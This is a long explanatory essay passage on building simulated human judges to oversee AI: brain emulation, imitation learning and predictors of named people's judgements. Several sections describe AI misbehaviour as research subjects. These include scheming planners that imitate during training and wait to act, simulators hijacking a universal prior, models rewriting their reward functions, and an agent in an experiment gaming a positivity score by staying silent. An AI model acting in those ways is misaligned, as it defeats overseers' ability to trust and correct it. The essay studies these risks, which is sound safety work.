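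The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986. BAAIWorm, a model from 2024, simulates 136 of those neurons in fine detail inside a virtual body with 96 muscles. Its builders checked their models of five neurons against electrical recordings and based the rest on neurons with similar functions. They then adjusted the connections until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms. The virtual worm zigzags towards a chemical much as a real one does.

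It reproduces no other behaviour, can't learn, and isn't a copy of any particular worm. Even in so simple an animal, up to 40 or 50% of synaptic connections can differ between individuals. The match with the recordings is also weaker evidence than it seems, because many different sets of connection strengths could produce similar activity.

Davy Deng, a doctoral student who works on digital brains at MIT, concludes in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that the worm's wiring alone must not contain enough information to emulate its brain, since scientists have had the wiring for decades and still can't do it. In an experiment that supports this, researchers used light to switch on neurons in the worm's head and watched which others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often took routes that the wiring didn't predict, because neurons also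 release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no worm simulation accounts for neuropeptides, a large family of these chemicals.

### A fly brain without a body

The fruit fly gives more reason for optimism. In 2024 a consortium published the connectome of one adult female's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Correcting the software's tracing took 33 person-years. Philip Shiu, also an author of the 2025 report, worked with colleagues to turn the connectome into a running model made of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons.

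The connectome supplied the relative strengths of the connections, and each neuron's predicted chemical messenger determined whether that neuron excited or inhibited others. Shiu's team had to choose only one number, which scales the strength of every synapse. They set it so that strongly stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons made a neuron that extends the fly's proboscis fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. They then stimulated and silenced other neurons in the model and compared the results with experiments on real flies. Of the model's 164 predictions, which were mainly about feeding and grooming, 91% were correct.

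This is strong evidence that wiring determines a lot of what a brain does, since the team fitted only one number. But the model has no body, its connections never change, and its neurons don't fire until someone stimulates them. The wiring came from one fly and the tests used others, so the results don't show whether the model shares the scanned fly's habits. Even genetically identical flies differ in whether they prefer to turn left or right, and the preference lasts for days.

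Other teams have built virtual fly bodies that walk and fly convincingly. In one, an artificial neural network trained to imitate real flies controls the movements, so its realistic flight is not evidence of an emulated brain. If someone attaches a connectome model to such a body, viewers need to know which movements come from that model and which from the trained controller.

### A cubic millimetre of mouse

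A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published data on one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. The researchers first recorded around 75,000 neurons in the living animal, in 14 sessions of 80 minutes. They then scanned the same tissue and found about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. By early 2025 people had fully corrected the tracing of only about 2% of the neurons.

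In a second project from 2025, Wang and colleagues used recordings, without a wiring diagram, to train an artificial network that predicts how neurons in the visual cortex respond to films. They trained its core on recordings from eight mice together and could then fit the outer layers to a new mouse. The network also predicted responses to films it had not been trained on. It copies something specific to each mouse, but as a simulation, much like Fan and colleagues' predictor of researchers' choices.

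Neither mouse project reproduced any behaviour. The McGovern Institute reports an estimate that mapping a whole mouse brain will take another 10 to 15 years.

### A human judge at $40,000 an hour

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. By 2025, the largest piece mapped down to its synapses was about a cubic millimetre, taken from an epilepsy patient during surgery. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, imaging a whole human brain within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes running in parallel. Experts needed more than 3.5 hours per neuron to correct the tracing in the surgical sample. At that rate, a whole brain would take 300 billion hours. One recent AI system makes this correction 84 times faster on good images, but a whole brain would still take 3.6 billion hours, or a year's work for nearly two million people.

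Running a detailed model in real time would take an exascale supercomputer, which performs at least a billion billion calculations per second. Some groups have already simulated networks as large as a human brain, but with simpler neurons and without a real person's wiring. The largest has 86 billion neurons, which its builders connected using MRI and other low-resolution scans. It ran on 14,012 graphics chips (GPUs), between 65 and 119 times slower than a real brain. After training on people's ratings of emotional images, its ratings correlated with theirs at 0.655. It can therefore judge in a very limited way, but because it learned from the ratings, the result doesn't show that a person's wiring would produce that person's opinions.

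A 2026 memo uses figures like these to estimate that scanning a human brain by electron microscope would cost around $100 billion. Expansion microscopy might reduce that to about $4 billion, if engineers can combine its best sample preparation with much faster microscopes. These estimates are rough, and an AI model that helped write the memo produced most of the appendices containing the calculations.

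The memo's estimate of the running cost starts from a detailed model that needs 1.4 × 10¹⁹ calculations per second. Most synapses are idle at any moment, so the computer could do fewer calculations by updating each one only when a spike arrives. It would still have to keep the state of 170 trillion synapses in fast memory. The memo estimates that this would take 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a central estimate of 20,000. At $2 per chip per hour, 20,000 chips would cost $40,000 an hour for one emulation.

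That central figure assumes that engineers can delete many of the weakest synapses, an assumption nobody has validated in a detailed brain simulation. Without deletions, the price doubles to $80,000. Deleting synapses might also change an emulated judge's verdicts.

The emulation might run at up to five times human speed, which would reduce the cost of an hour of thought to as little as $8,000. The table applies these prices to the kind of work described earlier, with a senior researcher at $200 an hour for comparison.

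| Task | Senior researcher | Emulation at five times human speed | Emulation at human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One proposal (40 minutes) | $133 | $5,300 | $27,000 |
| 10,000 proposals | $1.3 million | $53 million | $267 million |
| A working month (160 hours) | $32,000 | $1.3 million | $6.4 million |

An accurate emulation would presumably also need to sleep, and those hours would cost the same.

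These figures undercut some of the advantages of replacing a person with a program. A thousand copies of Feld would occupy 20 million H100s, half of the memo's estimate for the world's AI computing power at the end of 2026. At five times human speed, a simulated month would take six days rather than an afternoon. The price matters less for rare decisions. A company deciding whether to release a dangerous system could easily afford $27,000 for a verdict, but an optimiser that needs millions of verdicts during training would require a cheaper judge.

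Timing is a bigger obstacle. The memo's author expects AI that matches people at most work to arrive well before human emulation, so the AI that the judge was supposed to oversee would already be in use before the judge was ready. Even if that AI did all the intellectual work of developing emulation, the physical steps would take at least six months and probably more than a year. Neurons for experiments need one to three months to mature, and a cautious team would emulate a mouse before risking a person.

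### Frozen connections

Most existing models reproduce how signals spread through the network but keep the synapses fixed as they were when scanned. Such an emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes.

A judge needs longer than that. People can keep a sentence in mind through ongoing neural activity, but remembering it hours later depends on changes to synapses. A frozen Feld could react to a paragraph about plan A, but she might have forgotten it by the time she finished reading about plan B, and she could never build on a conclusion from the day before.

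Written notes would help a little. Operators could borrow Leake's idea of passing notes forward and restart a frozen Feld every few minutes with her own notes in front of her. But she would have to read the notes in those same few minutes, so she could never consider an argument too long to fit in that time. Leake's Felds are less limited because they have a normal memory for a day.

Predicting brain activity further ahead seems to take much more data. Simeon and colleagues trained artificial networks on brain recordings from 284 worms and could use them to predict about 20 steps of activity, or 14 seconds. Their results suggest that predicting 180 steps, about two minutes, would take recordings from around 8,400 worms. These networks didn't use the worm's wiring, so their limits may not apply to an emulation.

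Letting an emulation's connections change as a brain's do requires the correct learning rules, which are hard to measure. Ideally, researchers would watch the same synapses for days inside a working brain. But imaging synapses in enough detail for a connectome destroys the tissue, so researchers can do it only once. Neurons grown in a dish are easier to study but may not behave as they would in a brain.

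### Someone like Feld, but altered

Slightly wrong learning rules might produce a recognisable but changed person. Drugs show how sensitive these processes are. Some antidepressants alter how people process emotion, and benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair the formation of memories. Small genetic differences matter too. *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) mentions a common variant of the COMT gene, which affects how fast the brain breaks down dopamine and has links to working memory. According to the memo, an uploaded person might therefore turn out to be effectively drunk or insane.

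Small errors could also compound. Suppose the emulation strengthens a frequently used connection by 1% too much in every hour of thought. After 100 hours, the connection would be about 2.7 times too strong (1.01¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7). Real brains have mechanisms that counteract such changes, and an emulation would have to reproduce them correctly.

The comparison with drugs doesn't prove that the verdicts would be wrong. Many people take antidepressants and judge research well, and people can still think and speak after losing large amounts of brain tissue. An alteration is more likely to change a verdict when the decision is close. In the earlier example, Feld preferred plan A by only two points out of 100, so a slightly less cautious copy of her might choose plan B.

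### Checking a copy after the original has died

Because scanning destroys the brain, Feld would have to die to become a judge, and the checks on her copy would have to begin while she was alive. Linssen and Koene propose giving the person a wide range of tests of memory, reasoning, language and social understanding, and later giving the emulation the same tests. The emulation should match the person's results rather than score well, so a dyslexic person's emulation should be dyslexic too. Some tests would cover private memories, and others the person's professional field.

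The most useful test of an emulation as a judge would be to compare it with a sealed set of Feld's own verdicts. Suppose she compares 200 pairs of research plans before the scan, and the emulation later agrees with her on all 200. The true rate of disagreement on similar pairs could still be as high as 1.5%, by the statistical rule of thumb of dividing three by the number of trials. An optimiser might search specifically for plans in that 1.5%, or for plans unlike anything in the test.

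Linssen and Koene also want test results to guide the engineers' choices, such as how finely to divide time in the simulation. This is sensible, but if the engineers adjust the emulation until it agrees with Feld's 200 verdicts, that agreement no longer shows how well it would match new ones. The engineers would need to hold back some of her verdicts for a final test.

Even a good match in behaviour doesn't show that the emulation works the way the brain did. Two models with different internal settings can give the same answers on every test and then answer a new question differently. Recordings of Feld's neurons could help tell the models apart, but Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a human brain will never be feasible.

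The original's death would also rule out the best test of the copy's resistance, which is to ask the real Feld to rate the plans that an optimiser had found to please her copy. The emulation would start out extremely closely tied to one identifiable person, but she could no longer correct it.

Linssen and Koene consider a comprehensive set of tests necessary but not sufficient. They also expect a person's needs and goals to change after the loss of a biological body, so they suggest testing the emulation immediately. This would separate errors in the copy from later changes in the person's needs and goals, but it wouldn't show how the judge behaves after a month of work.

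Researchers could test the method on animals. They could teach a mouse a maze, scan its brain and check whether the emulation follows the route the mouse learned. The groundwork exists for one young zebrafish. A team recorded about 70,000 of its neurons for two hours during nine tasks, and researchers are mapping the same fish's wiring. Success with animals would show that a scan can preserve memories and habits, but it would be much weaker evidence that a scan can preserve someone's judgement of AI research.

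### Whether a faithful copy would stay trustworthy

Cole Wyeth argues in *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025) that a typical emulation, if it were a perfect copy, would care about its original at least a little, and that for some people the two could be almost perfectly aligned. Wyeth argues partly from introspection, expecting to feel attached to the original after becoming an emulation, and adds that both versions would still want to protect the same family and friends and solve the same problems. Wyeth later suggests modelling a person from their behaviour, without a scan.

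Wyeth allows for exceptions. Torture could turn almost any emulation against its original, and forced work without reward might too. An emulation that ran 10,000 times faster than everything around it might go insane. An emulation and its original would also diverge over time unless the emulation kept studying the original, and Wyeth suspects that close alignment eventually fails in most cases.

Several of these exceptions resemble the situation of a simulated judge, who would work in isolation on tasks that somebody else chose. If the scan kills Feld, the copy would also have no original to care about or study. But it would still have her family and her concerns, which may matter most.

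A judge also needs to do more than care about one person. *3. Uploading*, an essay on the ethics of uploaded minds, argues that emulations are not aligned with humanity because humans are not aligned with one another. People need laws and locks to live together safely, and few rulers with absolute power have served their citizens well. On this view, even a very moral person would be dangerous with superhuman abilities. A judge who only returns verdicts has less power than a dictator, but those verdicts could have enormous influence if an optimiser acts on them. Wyeth would accept part of this criticism, since the proposal aims only to align an AI with one person and rejects the idea of a single set of "human values".

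The 2026 memo questions whether a human copy would be more trustworthy than an AI, because developers can inspect a language model's internal states more easily than a brain's and will have spent far more effort on designing and testing the model. It also expresses doubt that even a perfect copy would stay trustworthy in conditions that no human has experienced. Feld, for example, has never woken up without a body, met a hundred copies of herself or learned that her operators will reset her in an hour.

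The claim about inspection is the weaker point. Being able to read a model's internal states doesn't mean anyone fully understands them, and some models have rewritten their own reward functions in experiments. Feld has decades of decisions behind her, and her colleagues know how she behaves when she is tired or under pressure. The point about unfamiliar conditions is harder to answer, because nothing in her record covers them. Operators could keep conditions closer to ordinary life by running the emulation at normal speed, for a few hours at a time, with company, but they would then lose much of what made it more useful than a living researcher. Even a copy that stayed loyal would be as open to persuasion as Feld herself.

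### The moral cost of a disposable judge

A reader commenting on *3. Uploading* suggested that researchers could make an emulation safer by monitoring and editing it, since they would have complete access to its brain. The reader admitted that this would mean enslaving and experimenting on something like a human mind, and said they would accept it only to save humanity.

Bradley and Saad imagine a company in 2080 that builds Emma, an emulation based on the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. At first, her states are too incoherent for her to have beliefs or desires. After the equivalent of several million years of processing, her mind resembles that of someone dreaming or in psychosis, and she needs about another million years before she can think clearly. The company then puts her through safety tests in a sealed virtual environment. To make her safe, it confines her, keeps her under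 surveillance and changes her goals.

Each of these steps is a normal precaution with software but could be a serious wrong to a person. Bradley and Saad name wrongful destruction, systematic deception and the infliction of suffering among the ethical problems. They hold that a system merits moral consideration if there is a non-negligible chance that it has interests of its own, so their argument doesn't require proof that Emma is conscious. They think it may be possible to align such a system ethically, but they see a strong presumption against creating one and want developers to wait until the ethical problems are resolved.

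An emulation of Feld might avoid Emma's long confusion if the scan worked the first time. A team that had to correct the emulation's learning rules by trial and error would probably create many damaged versions of Feld before one worked. Operators would then treat the working version in the ways that make a simulated judge convenient, by isolating her, lying to her to test her honesty, and erasing her memory so they could ask the same question again. Erasing an hour might be no worse than the amnesia some sedatives cause, but deleting a copy that has lived and worked for a month is much closer to killing someone.

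People do not yet agree on how to treat such copies. Linssen and Koene note disagreement about which mental abilities give an emulation moral status, and raise the possibility that a suffering emulation could ask its operator to end the simulation and destroy the backups. *3. Uploading* argues that emulations should have human rights, with all copies of one person sharing a single vote. Feld could consent to the work before her scan, but one of her copies might change its mind after a week. If the operators then reset it, they would erase its objection and its memory of that week.

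## Learning to imitate one person instead of scanning a brain

In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Cole Wyeth also proposes a way to copy a person such as Nora Feld without the fatal scan. Developers would record her at work and train a neural network to predict what she does next, until the network works as an emulation.

Training a program to act as a person does is called *imitation learning*. Fan and colleagues' predictors of researchers do something similar for a single kind of choice. Wyeth wants a network that also gets new kinds of choice right because it has learned to reproduce the process in Feld's head. A brain simulation would get these right automatically, since people use the same brain for new and old tasks.

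### Brain recordings that get older

The developers collect a large record of what Feld does in different situations. Each training example pairs a situation with her next action, and training adjusts the network to give that action a higher probability.

Behaviour alone leaves a lot unexplained, so Wyeth would also feed the network recordings of Feld's brain activity and other measurements of her body. These make her next action much easier to predict, perhaps too easy. If the recording runs up to the moment she types "plan A", the network can detect the signal on its way to her fingers. It would then learn to read off decisions she had already made, and would be useless without her there to make them.

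Wyeth's solution is to make the recordings gradually older. Early in training, the network might receive a recording of Feld's brain from a tenth of a second earlier, later from ten seconds earlier, and eventually from ten minutes earlier. To predict her next action from ten-minute-old data, the network has to compute what her brain did in between, as an emulation would.

But if a colleague phones Feld with bad news during those ten minutes, a network that has to predict her reaction also has to predict the call, so it would be learning about the colleague and the news as well as about Feld. In a note added to the top of the post, Wyeth calls this the biggest obstacle. The network's inputs must include everything outside Feld that affects her, so that she is the only thing left to predict. This would take a very carefully constructed environment, and Wyeth isn't sure how hard that would be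 to build. A closed room with every input recorded, like the one in Christiano's definition, might work, but it would limit the situations in which anyone could observe her.

Wyeth also pleads with developers not to start from a large pretrained model. A network trained from scratch on Feld probably wouldn't start out much smarter than she is, even if the other precautions failed. A pretrained model may already have abilities she lacks, and it has learned from the writing of millions of other people. One reader described making approximate copies of people by giving a language model a very long prompt. Wyeth replied that this was worse than training the model further, and that even further training was unlikely to produce an emulation that handles new situations properly.

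Training a network from scratch takes a lot of data, though. Fan and colleagues could use only 15 choices per researcher because their system was not trained from scratch. Feld is awake for about 5,800 hours a year, and nobody knows whether that is enough to train a network on nothing else.

Feld learns while she works, so the network also has to change as she would. A network that stops learning after training has the same weakness as an emulation with frozen synapses. Wyeth wants a theory of how to imitate someone who is still learning, but reports little progress on it so far. Short runs might be useful sooner. An emulation that ran for only twenty seconds could warn the person it emulates that they were about to take a step in their reasoning they would regret.

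Another reader suggested letting an AI build a model of the whole world, including Feld, and then extracting the part that represents her. That part would stay up to date as she changed, and developers could use it to predict how she would react to facts she doesn't know. But they would first have to find it among the network's internal representations. Wyeth thought this was technically harder than pure imitation.

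### Predicting Feld and being Feld

A network that predicts Feld perfectly might still not think as she does. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) points out that anyone can make up a string of random words ending in "mongo", but a mind that heard the earlier words and gave "mongo" a 20% chance of coming next would need to be far more capable than the speaker. Similarly, an actress who can work out which mistakes Feld will make, and then makes them on stage, isn't as error-prone as Feld. Wyeth calls this figure the *alien actress*.

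Suppose Feld, asked which plan is safer, would say "plan A" with probability 0.5, "plan B" with probability 0.3 and "I can't tell" with probability 0.2. A perfect simulation of her, run once, gives each answer with the same probability, so it matches the real Feld's answer only 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). A program that always says "plan A" matches her 50% of the time, even though it is a much worse copy.

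During training, the network must therefore assign a probability to every possible answer, rather than give a single simulated answer to compare with the real one. The penalty is −ln q, where q is the probability the network gave to the answer Feld chose. The table shows the average penalty for several forecasts.

| Probabilities for A, B and "can't tell" | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 (correct) | 1.03 |
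| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 1.10 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.26 |
| 1, 0, 0 (one sampled answer, treated as certain) | Infinite |

The correct forecast does best, but it takes more computation than a single answer. If the network had only a simulation of Feld, it would have to run it many times and count the "plan A" answers. A hundred runs would usually give the probability of "plan A" to within ten percentage points, and 10,000 would usually give it to within one.

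Longer answers make this much worse. Suppose Feld's written verdict involves 20 choices like this one, and each depends on thoughts that don't appear in the text. To forecast the 21st choice, the network could rerun the simulation from the start and keep only the runs that match what she has written so far. Even the likeliest sequence of 20 choices has a probability of only 0.5²⁰, so it would keep about one run in a million.

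Training would favor forecasting methods that need less computation, so it might produce a reasoning process inside the network that is smarter than Feld and only imitates her. Wyeth accepts this argument. Such a process might not have long-term goals of its own, but there is no guarantee that it would keep answering as Feld would on questions unlike those in training.

Some of Yudkowsky's readers thought the argument proved less than its title claims. A task can be harder than being human without any particular network becoming good at it, and people also do many tasks imperfectly. Others defended a narrower reading, that training on prediction keeps rewarding ability after the network reaches human level. Even this narrower reading is a reason to worry about simulated judges.

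Wyeth thinks the problem goes away if the person is deterministic. Suppose Feld's brain state and the question together guarantee that she will say "plan A". One run of the simulation then gives "plan A", and the correct forecast is 1, 0, 0. The same computation produces both, so an actress has no advantage over a simulation. This is another reason to include brain recordings, which might turn a forecast of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 into one of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01.

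Determinism helps only if the network can see enough of the starting state. Yudkowsky gives the example of text that contains the output of a hash function (a scrambling procedure that is very hard to reverse) followed by the input. Such text is easy to write, but predicting the input requires reversing the hash, even though the function is deterministic. A deterministic Feld whose thoughts are hidden could be just as hard to predict. Wyeth's old recordings hide more and more of her thoughts, so by the end of training the network faces the original problem again. The plan relies on the network learning to simulate her while the task is easy and continuing when it gets harder. Developers could test this cheaply by training a network to imitate a small artificial agent whose workings they already know.

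### Short programs with someone else inside

A different danger arises when a predictor prefers short programs, as Christiano's definition does. The standard mathematical version of this preference is the *universal prior*, or Solomonoff prior. It gives every possible program a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. To predict Feld's next keystroke, a predictor using this prior discards the programs that don't match her keystrokes so far and combines the predictions of the rest by weight.

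Christiano warned about such methods in *Hazards for formal specifications* (2011), the year before he published his definition. He pointed out that if the universe follows simple deterministic laws, the best description of a person may be little more than a description of the universe, with nothing specific to that person. He also considered the possibility that someone with far more computing power is simulating the people who do the measuring. The simulator could control the result by altering what they observe, without their noticing.

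In 2016 he extended this into an argument that the universal prior may be "malign". Xu (2020) explains the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* using programs that predict what a human types next. One program simulates the person and their surroundings, another simulates the Earth, and a third simulates the entire universe from the beginning. A fourth simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours and report what the person types. The prior doesn't penalize any of them for running time. If the fourth program is short enough, the inhabitants of the universe it simulates control part of the prediction, and they may have goals of their own.

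Suppose the shortest honest program for Feld is 5,000 bits long and the shortest one with scheming inhabitants is 4,990. Both match her record perfectly, because the inhabitants must predict well until a decision they care about if they are to influence it. The scheming program is ten bits shorter, so it gets 1,024 (2¹⁰) times the weight and accounts for 99.9% of the prediction when Feld judges plan B. If it were ten bits longer than the honest program, it would account for only 0.1%.

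Xu argues that a program that predicts honestly and then cheats need not be longer than one that only predicts. The program can simulate a universe whose inhabitants evolve and think of cheating themselves, so nobody has to write the cheating into it. A program for a simple universe can be very short. Xu estimates about 16 bytes, with a range of 10 to 1,000, for the Game of Life (a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules), a starting pattern that might lead to intelligent life, and a rule for reading the output.

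The honest program also needs bits to specify where in the universe Feld's keyboard is. The inhabitants can ignore places they don't care about. Xu guesses that they would concentrate on between one in a million and one in a billion universes, and on one decision in a thousand. Together these choices would save 30 to 40 bits. Even the shortest universe in Xu's range takes 80 bits to describe, so the argument requires a further saving.

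Wyeth used to think that if a sound method of prediction takes simulators seriously, then people should too, and there is no attack. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) describes how conversations at a conference with Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat and others partly changed this view. The universal prior has no built-in assumption that it is running on a computer or that its data come from a living person. The data could just as well come from the inside of a star. An honest program therefore needs extra bits to pick out an inhabited planet, while simulators who only want to influence decision-makers avoid most of those bits. Wyeth couldn't tell whether this saves more bits than it takes to specify the simulators' universe.

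Many other conditions would have to hold. The other universe must produce intelligent life fairly early, and that life must care about influencing universes it can never visit. It also needs enormous computing power and perhaps agreements with rival simulators. Wyeth guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice. Another sceptic writes in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* that they have never found the argument convincing. The discussion there is mainly about whether the simulators could understand the prior well enough to control its predictions with less computing power than it takes to use the prior. One reply was that such differences in computing power are common, because some algorithms solve the same problem far more efficiently than others.

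*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* applies the worry to a case much like a simulated judge, in which people ask a predictor what a human in a sealed room will say after thinking for a year. Aliens who want to influence the answer could build real planets that resemble Earth and interfere with the people in the rooms there, so that most of the rooms matching the data are on the aliens' planets. Penalising programs that need a lot of computation might not help, because a program could reason briefly about how likely such planets are instead of simulating them. A reader doubted this, since the program would still have to work out what the aliens wanted the person to say.

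Nobody can run the universal prior, so this is mainly a problem for judges that are defined but not built, such as Christiano's and Leake's, whose formulas weight programs by simplicity. Wyeth's network would search a much smaller set of programs. The same post suggests that some very large networks could still share the problem. It reports Christiano's view that networks in which every step of the computation has its own adjustable numbers are probably safe, because a simulated civilisation would take far too many steps to fit.

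### The case that imitation is safe

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would let everyone die if they did. An AI that did both would be a terrible imitation of a person, so an advanced imitator very probably wouldn't. They conclude that anyone who predicts otherwise needs a very careful argument, and they reply to six opposing arguments.

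One of the six is the argument about simulators. Cohen and Hutter compare two explanations of Feld's record. In the first, the data come from a randomly chosen world that is important and exploitable. In the second, intelligent beings choose such a world at random and broadcast data from it. The second contains everything in the first and adds the beings, so it should be longer. The beings also have to find Feld's keyboard among all the possible sources of data, which is no easier for them than for anyone else.

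The disagreement with Xu is therefore about whether it takes fewer bits to specify what makes a world important and exploitable or to specify a tiny universe whose inhabitants work that out for themselves. Nobody has written either program. Cohen and Hutter add that if the second program were shorter, people should believe the same about their own lives.

Cohen and Hutter also discuss whether a dangerous planner might form inside an imitator. In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, Krueger (2019) argues that a network that imitates human decisions well should end up containing something like the planning process behind them. Cohen and Hutter's version of the worry is that "achieve X as well as possible" may be a simpler rule than "achieve X as a human would", and that the best way to achieve X might involve taking over the world. They reply that no human has ever pursued a goal that way,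 so the rule doesn't fit the data. Another argument is that a planner inside the network could carry out its own schemes. They reply that a plan is only an output, so even if a network worked out which emails Feld would send to order computers, no computers would arrive unless something sent the emails.

The hardest case is a planner that deliberately imitates Feld during training and waits for a chance to act. Cohen and Hutter argue that training should replace this planner with something simpler or more useful, because another part of the network must already be predicting what Feld would do, and the planner only does the trivial job of approving the result. They are less confident about this reply than about the others, because it depends on how the network is built.

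The main argument assumes that the imitator is accurate in situations nobody has recorded, including ones in which it has far more power than any human has ever had. There is little historical evidence of what Feld would do with that much power. Wyeth, who is more doubtful, suspects that imitation with very large networks is unsafe by default and claims only that some safe method should exist. The conclusion is also narrow, because an imitator that would never cause human extinction could still choose plan B.

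### What an imitator can't rule out

A second paper by Cohen and Hutter, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024, with Bengio and another colleague), reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about unfamiliar situations. It studies an ideal imitator that considers many models of a person and weights them by simplicity and by how well they fit the record.

For any model of Feld, there is a second model that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, and from then on pursues a simple goal as effectively as possible. If the second model takes Δ more bits to write, its weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the first model's. With a Δ of 20 bits, that is about one millionth. Data from before the event cannot reduce this ratio, because the two models make the same predictions until then. More data does rule out simple events as triggers, but extremely slowly.

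This result doesn't contradict the case for safety, because an imitator running alone would rarely act on a one-in-a-million possibility. The danger comes from adding an optimiser that looks for such possibilities. Cohen and colleagues demonstrated this with the language model Mixtral as a teacher talking to a student. They trained an agent to make the student's replies sound positive, while limiting how far the whole conversation could depart from what Mixtral would have written.

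The agent, playing the teacher, learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. The stricter limit let the agent depart from Mixtral roughly enough to produce behaviour that Mixtral would show once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly answer a student with silence. Another language model compared transcripts and preferred the original Mixtral to the agent 85% of the time under the stricter limit and 89% under the looser one. The experiment supports only part of the theory, because Mixtral imitates no single person and isn't an ideal imitator.

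Their remedy is an imitator that asks for help, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) developed in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. It keeps the most plausible models of the person and gives each answer the lowest probability that any of those models assigns to it. It asks the real person with the remaining probability.

| | Plan A | Plan B | Can't tell | Ask Feld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
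| Model 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | – |
| Model 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | – |
| Model 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | – |
| Imitator | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

If one of the models is correct, the imitator is never more likely than Feld to give any particular answer, so it never gives an answer that she would never give. It also asks less often over time, since the cubes of its probabilities of asking have a finite sum even over an infinite future.

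Nobody knows how to compute this imitator efficiently. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained networks might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend this when a mistake could be catastrophic, because the group might not include a model close enough to the real person. The method also needs Feld to be available, which removes much of the reason for simulating her. The models of her would tend to disagree most about plans unlike anything in her record, so the imitator would send those plans back to her most often.

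## Trained predictors of named people's judgements

An imitator that relies on Feld for help still takes up her time, and her best verdicts are slow because she reads the plan properly, checks its evidence and argues about it with colleagues first. At 40 minutes each, 1,000 such verdicts would take her about 667 hours. First impressions of the same plans, at 30 seconds each, would take just over eight hours. If a model could predict her considered verdicts mainly from her first impressions, training a simulated judge would take much less of her time.

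### From first impression to considered verdict

Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, tested whether a model could predict the judgements people reach after deliberation. They were partly motivated by AI alignment. In *Predicting Slow Judgment*, Evans describes an agent that takes whichever action people would approve of most after a slow judgement. Nobody has time to deliberate over every action such an agent considers, so a model has to predict what people would conclude. First impressions are a poor substitute because they can miss serious flaws. The 2018 report gives the example of a video lecture that seems useful at a glance but turns out, after careful research, to be full of errors. An agent that optimised for predicted first impressions would produce plans with the same problem.

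Volunteers recruited through social media answered two kinds of question. In the Fermi task they estimated quantities without looking anything up, judging for example whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. In the Politifact task they judged whether a statement by an American politician or journalist was true, and could search the web. For Fermi questions, each person gave a probability after 15 seconds and could change it during the next 60 seconds and again during a further 180. For political statements, the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. The Fermi data contained 18,577 judgements from 619 people, and the political data contained 7,974 from 594.

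The models had to predict each person's final probability. Evans and colleagues scored them by the average of

(predicted probability − person's probability)²,

so lower is better. They also repeated the test after removing the final judgements from 97% of the training examples, to imitate a data set made up almost entirely of quick guesses.

| Method | Fermi | Fermi, mostly quick guesses | Political | Political, mostly quick guesses |
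|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Linear regression on everyone's answers | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| Neural network that models people and questions | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.129 |
| Always predict the correct answer | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 |

The regression cut the error by 29% on Fermi questions and 10% on political ones, compared with always predicting 50%. It kept more than half of that improvement when most of the slow judgements were missing, which is mildly encouraging for using data that is quicker to collect. But it pooled everybody's answers to a question and ignored who was answering, so it modelled the crowd. It also ignored the content of the question, so it had no basis for predicting answers to a question that nobody had answered.

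Predicting the correct answer with full confidence was worse than always predicting 50%, because people were often unsure or wrong. A good predictor of Feld must likewise reproduce her errors. An AI that identified the safer plan with certainty could still predict badly what she would say about the plans.

Evans and colleagues mainly blamed their data. Extra time changed people's answers less than the researchers had hoped. Half the participants answered five questions or fewer, which made it hard to distinguish personal differences from noise, and the best two-thirds of participants may not have differed in skill. Each task also had fewer than 2,500 questions, too few for the models to learn to predict from a question's wording whether people would find it hard. Modern language models already contain a lot of information about whales and American politics, so they should be able to use the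 wording much more easily, but they can't make up for having only five answers from someone. The team also began a test much closer to Feld's job, in which researchers judged how useful machine-learning papers were for their own work, but too few volunteers took part.

A recent experiment suggests that better language models don't automatically solve the problem. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) took 100 groups of people who had discussed the Wason task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Shao matched each group with a group of language-model agents, one per participant, and gave each agent the answer its human counterpart had held before the discussion.

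The agents reached full agreement far more often than the people did. Part of the difference came from participation, since about a fifth of the people never posted a message and the agents almost always did. Shao corrected for this kind of mismatch in two ways and got nearly the same result. Full agreement was about 34 percentage points more common among agents in chat mode than among people, and about 44 points more common in reasoning mode. This shows that a correct starting opinion is not enough to reproduce what happens when people argue. It doesn't show how often an agent got its own person's final answer wrong, because Shao compared the outcomes of groups. The agents were also closer to prompted personas than to trained predictors.

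### Ranking drafts on someone's behalf

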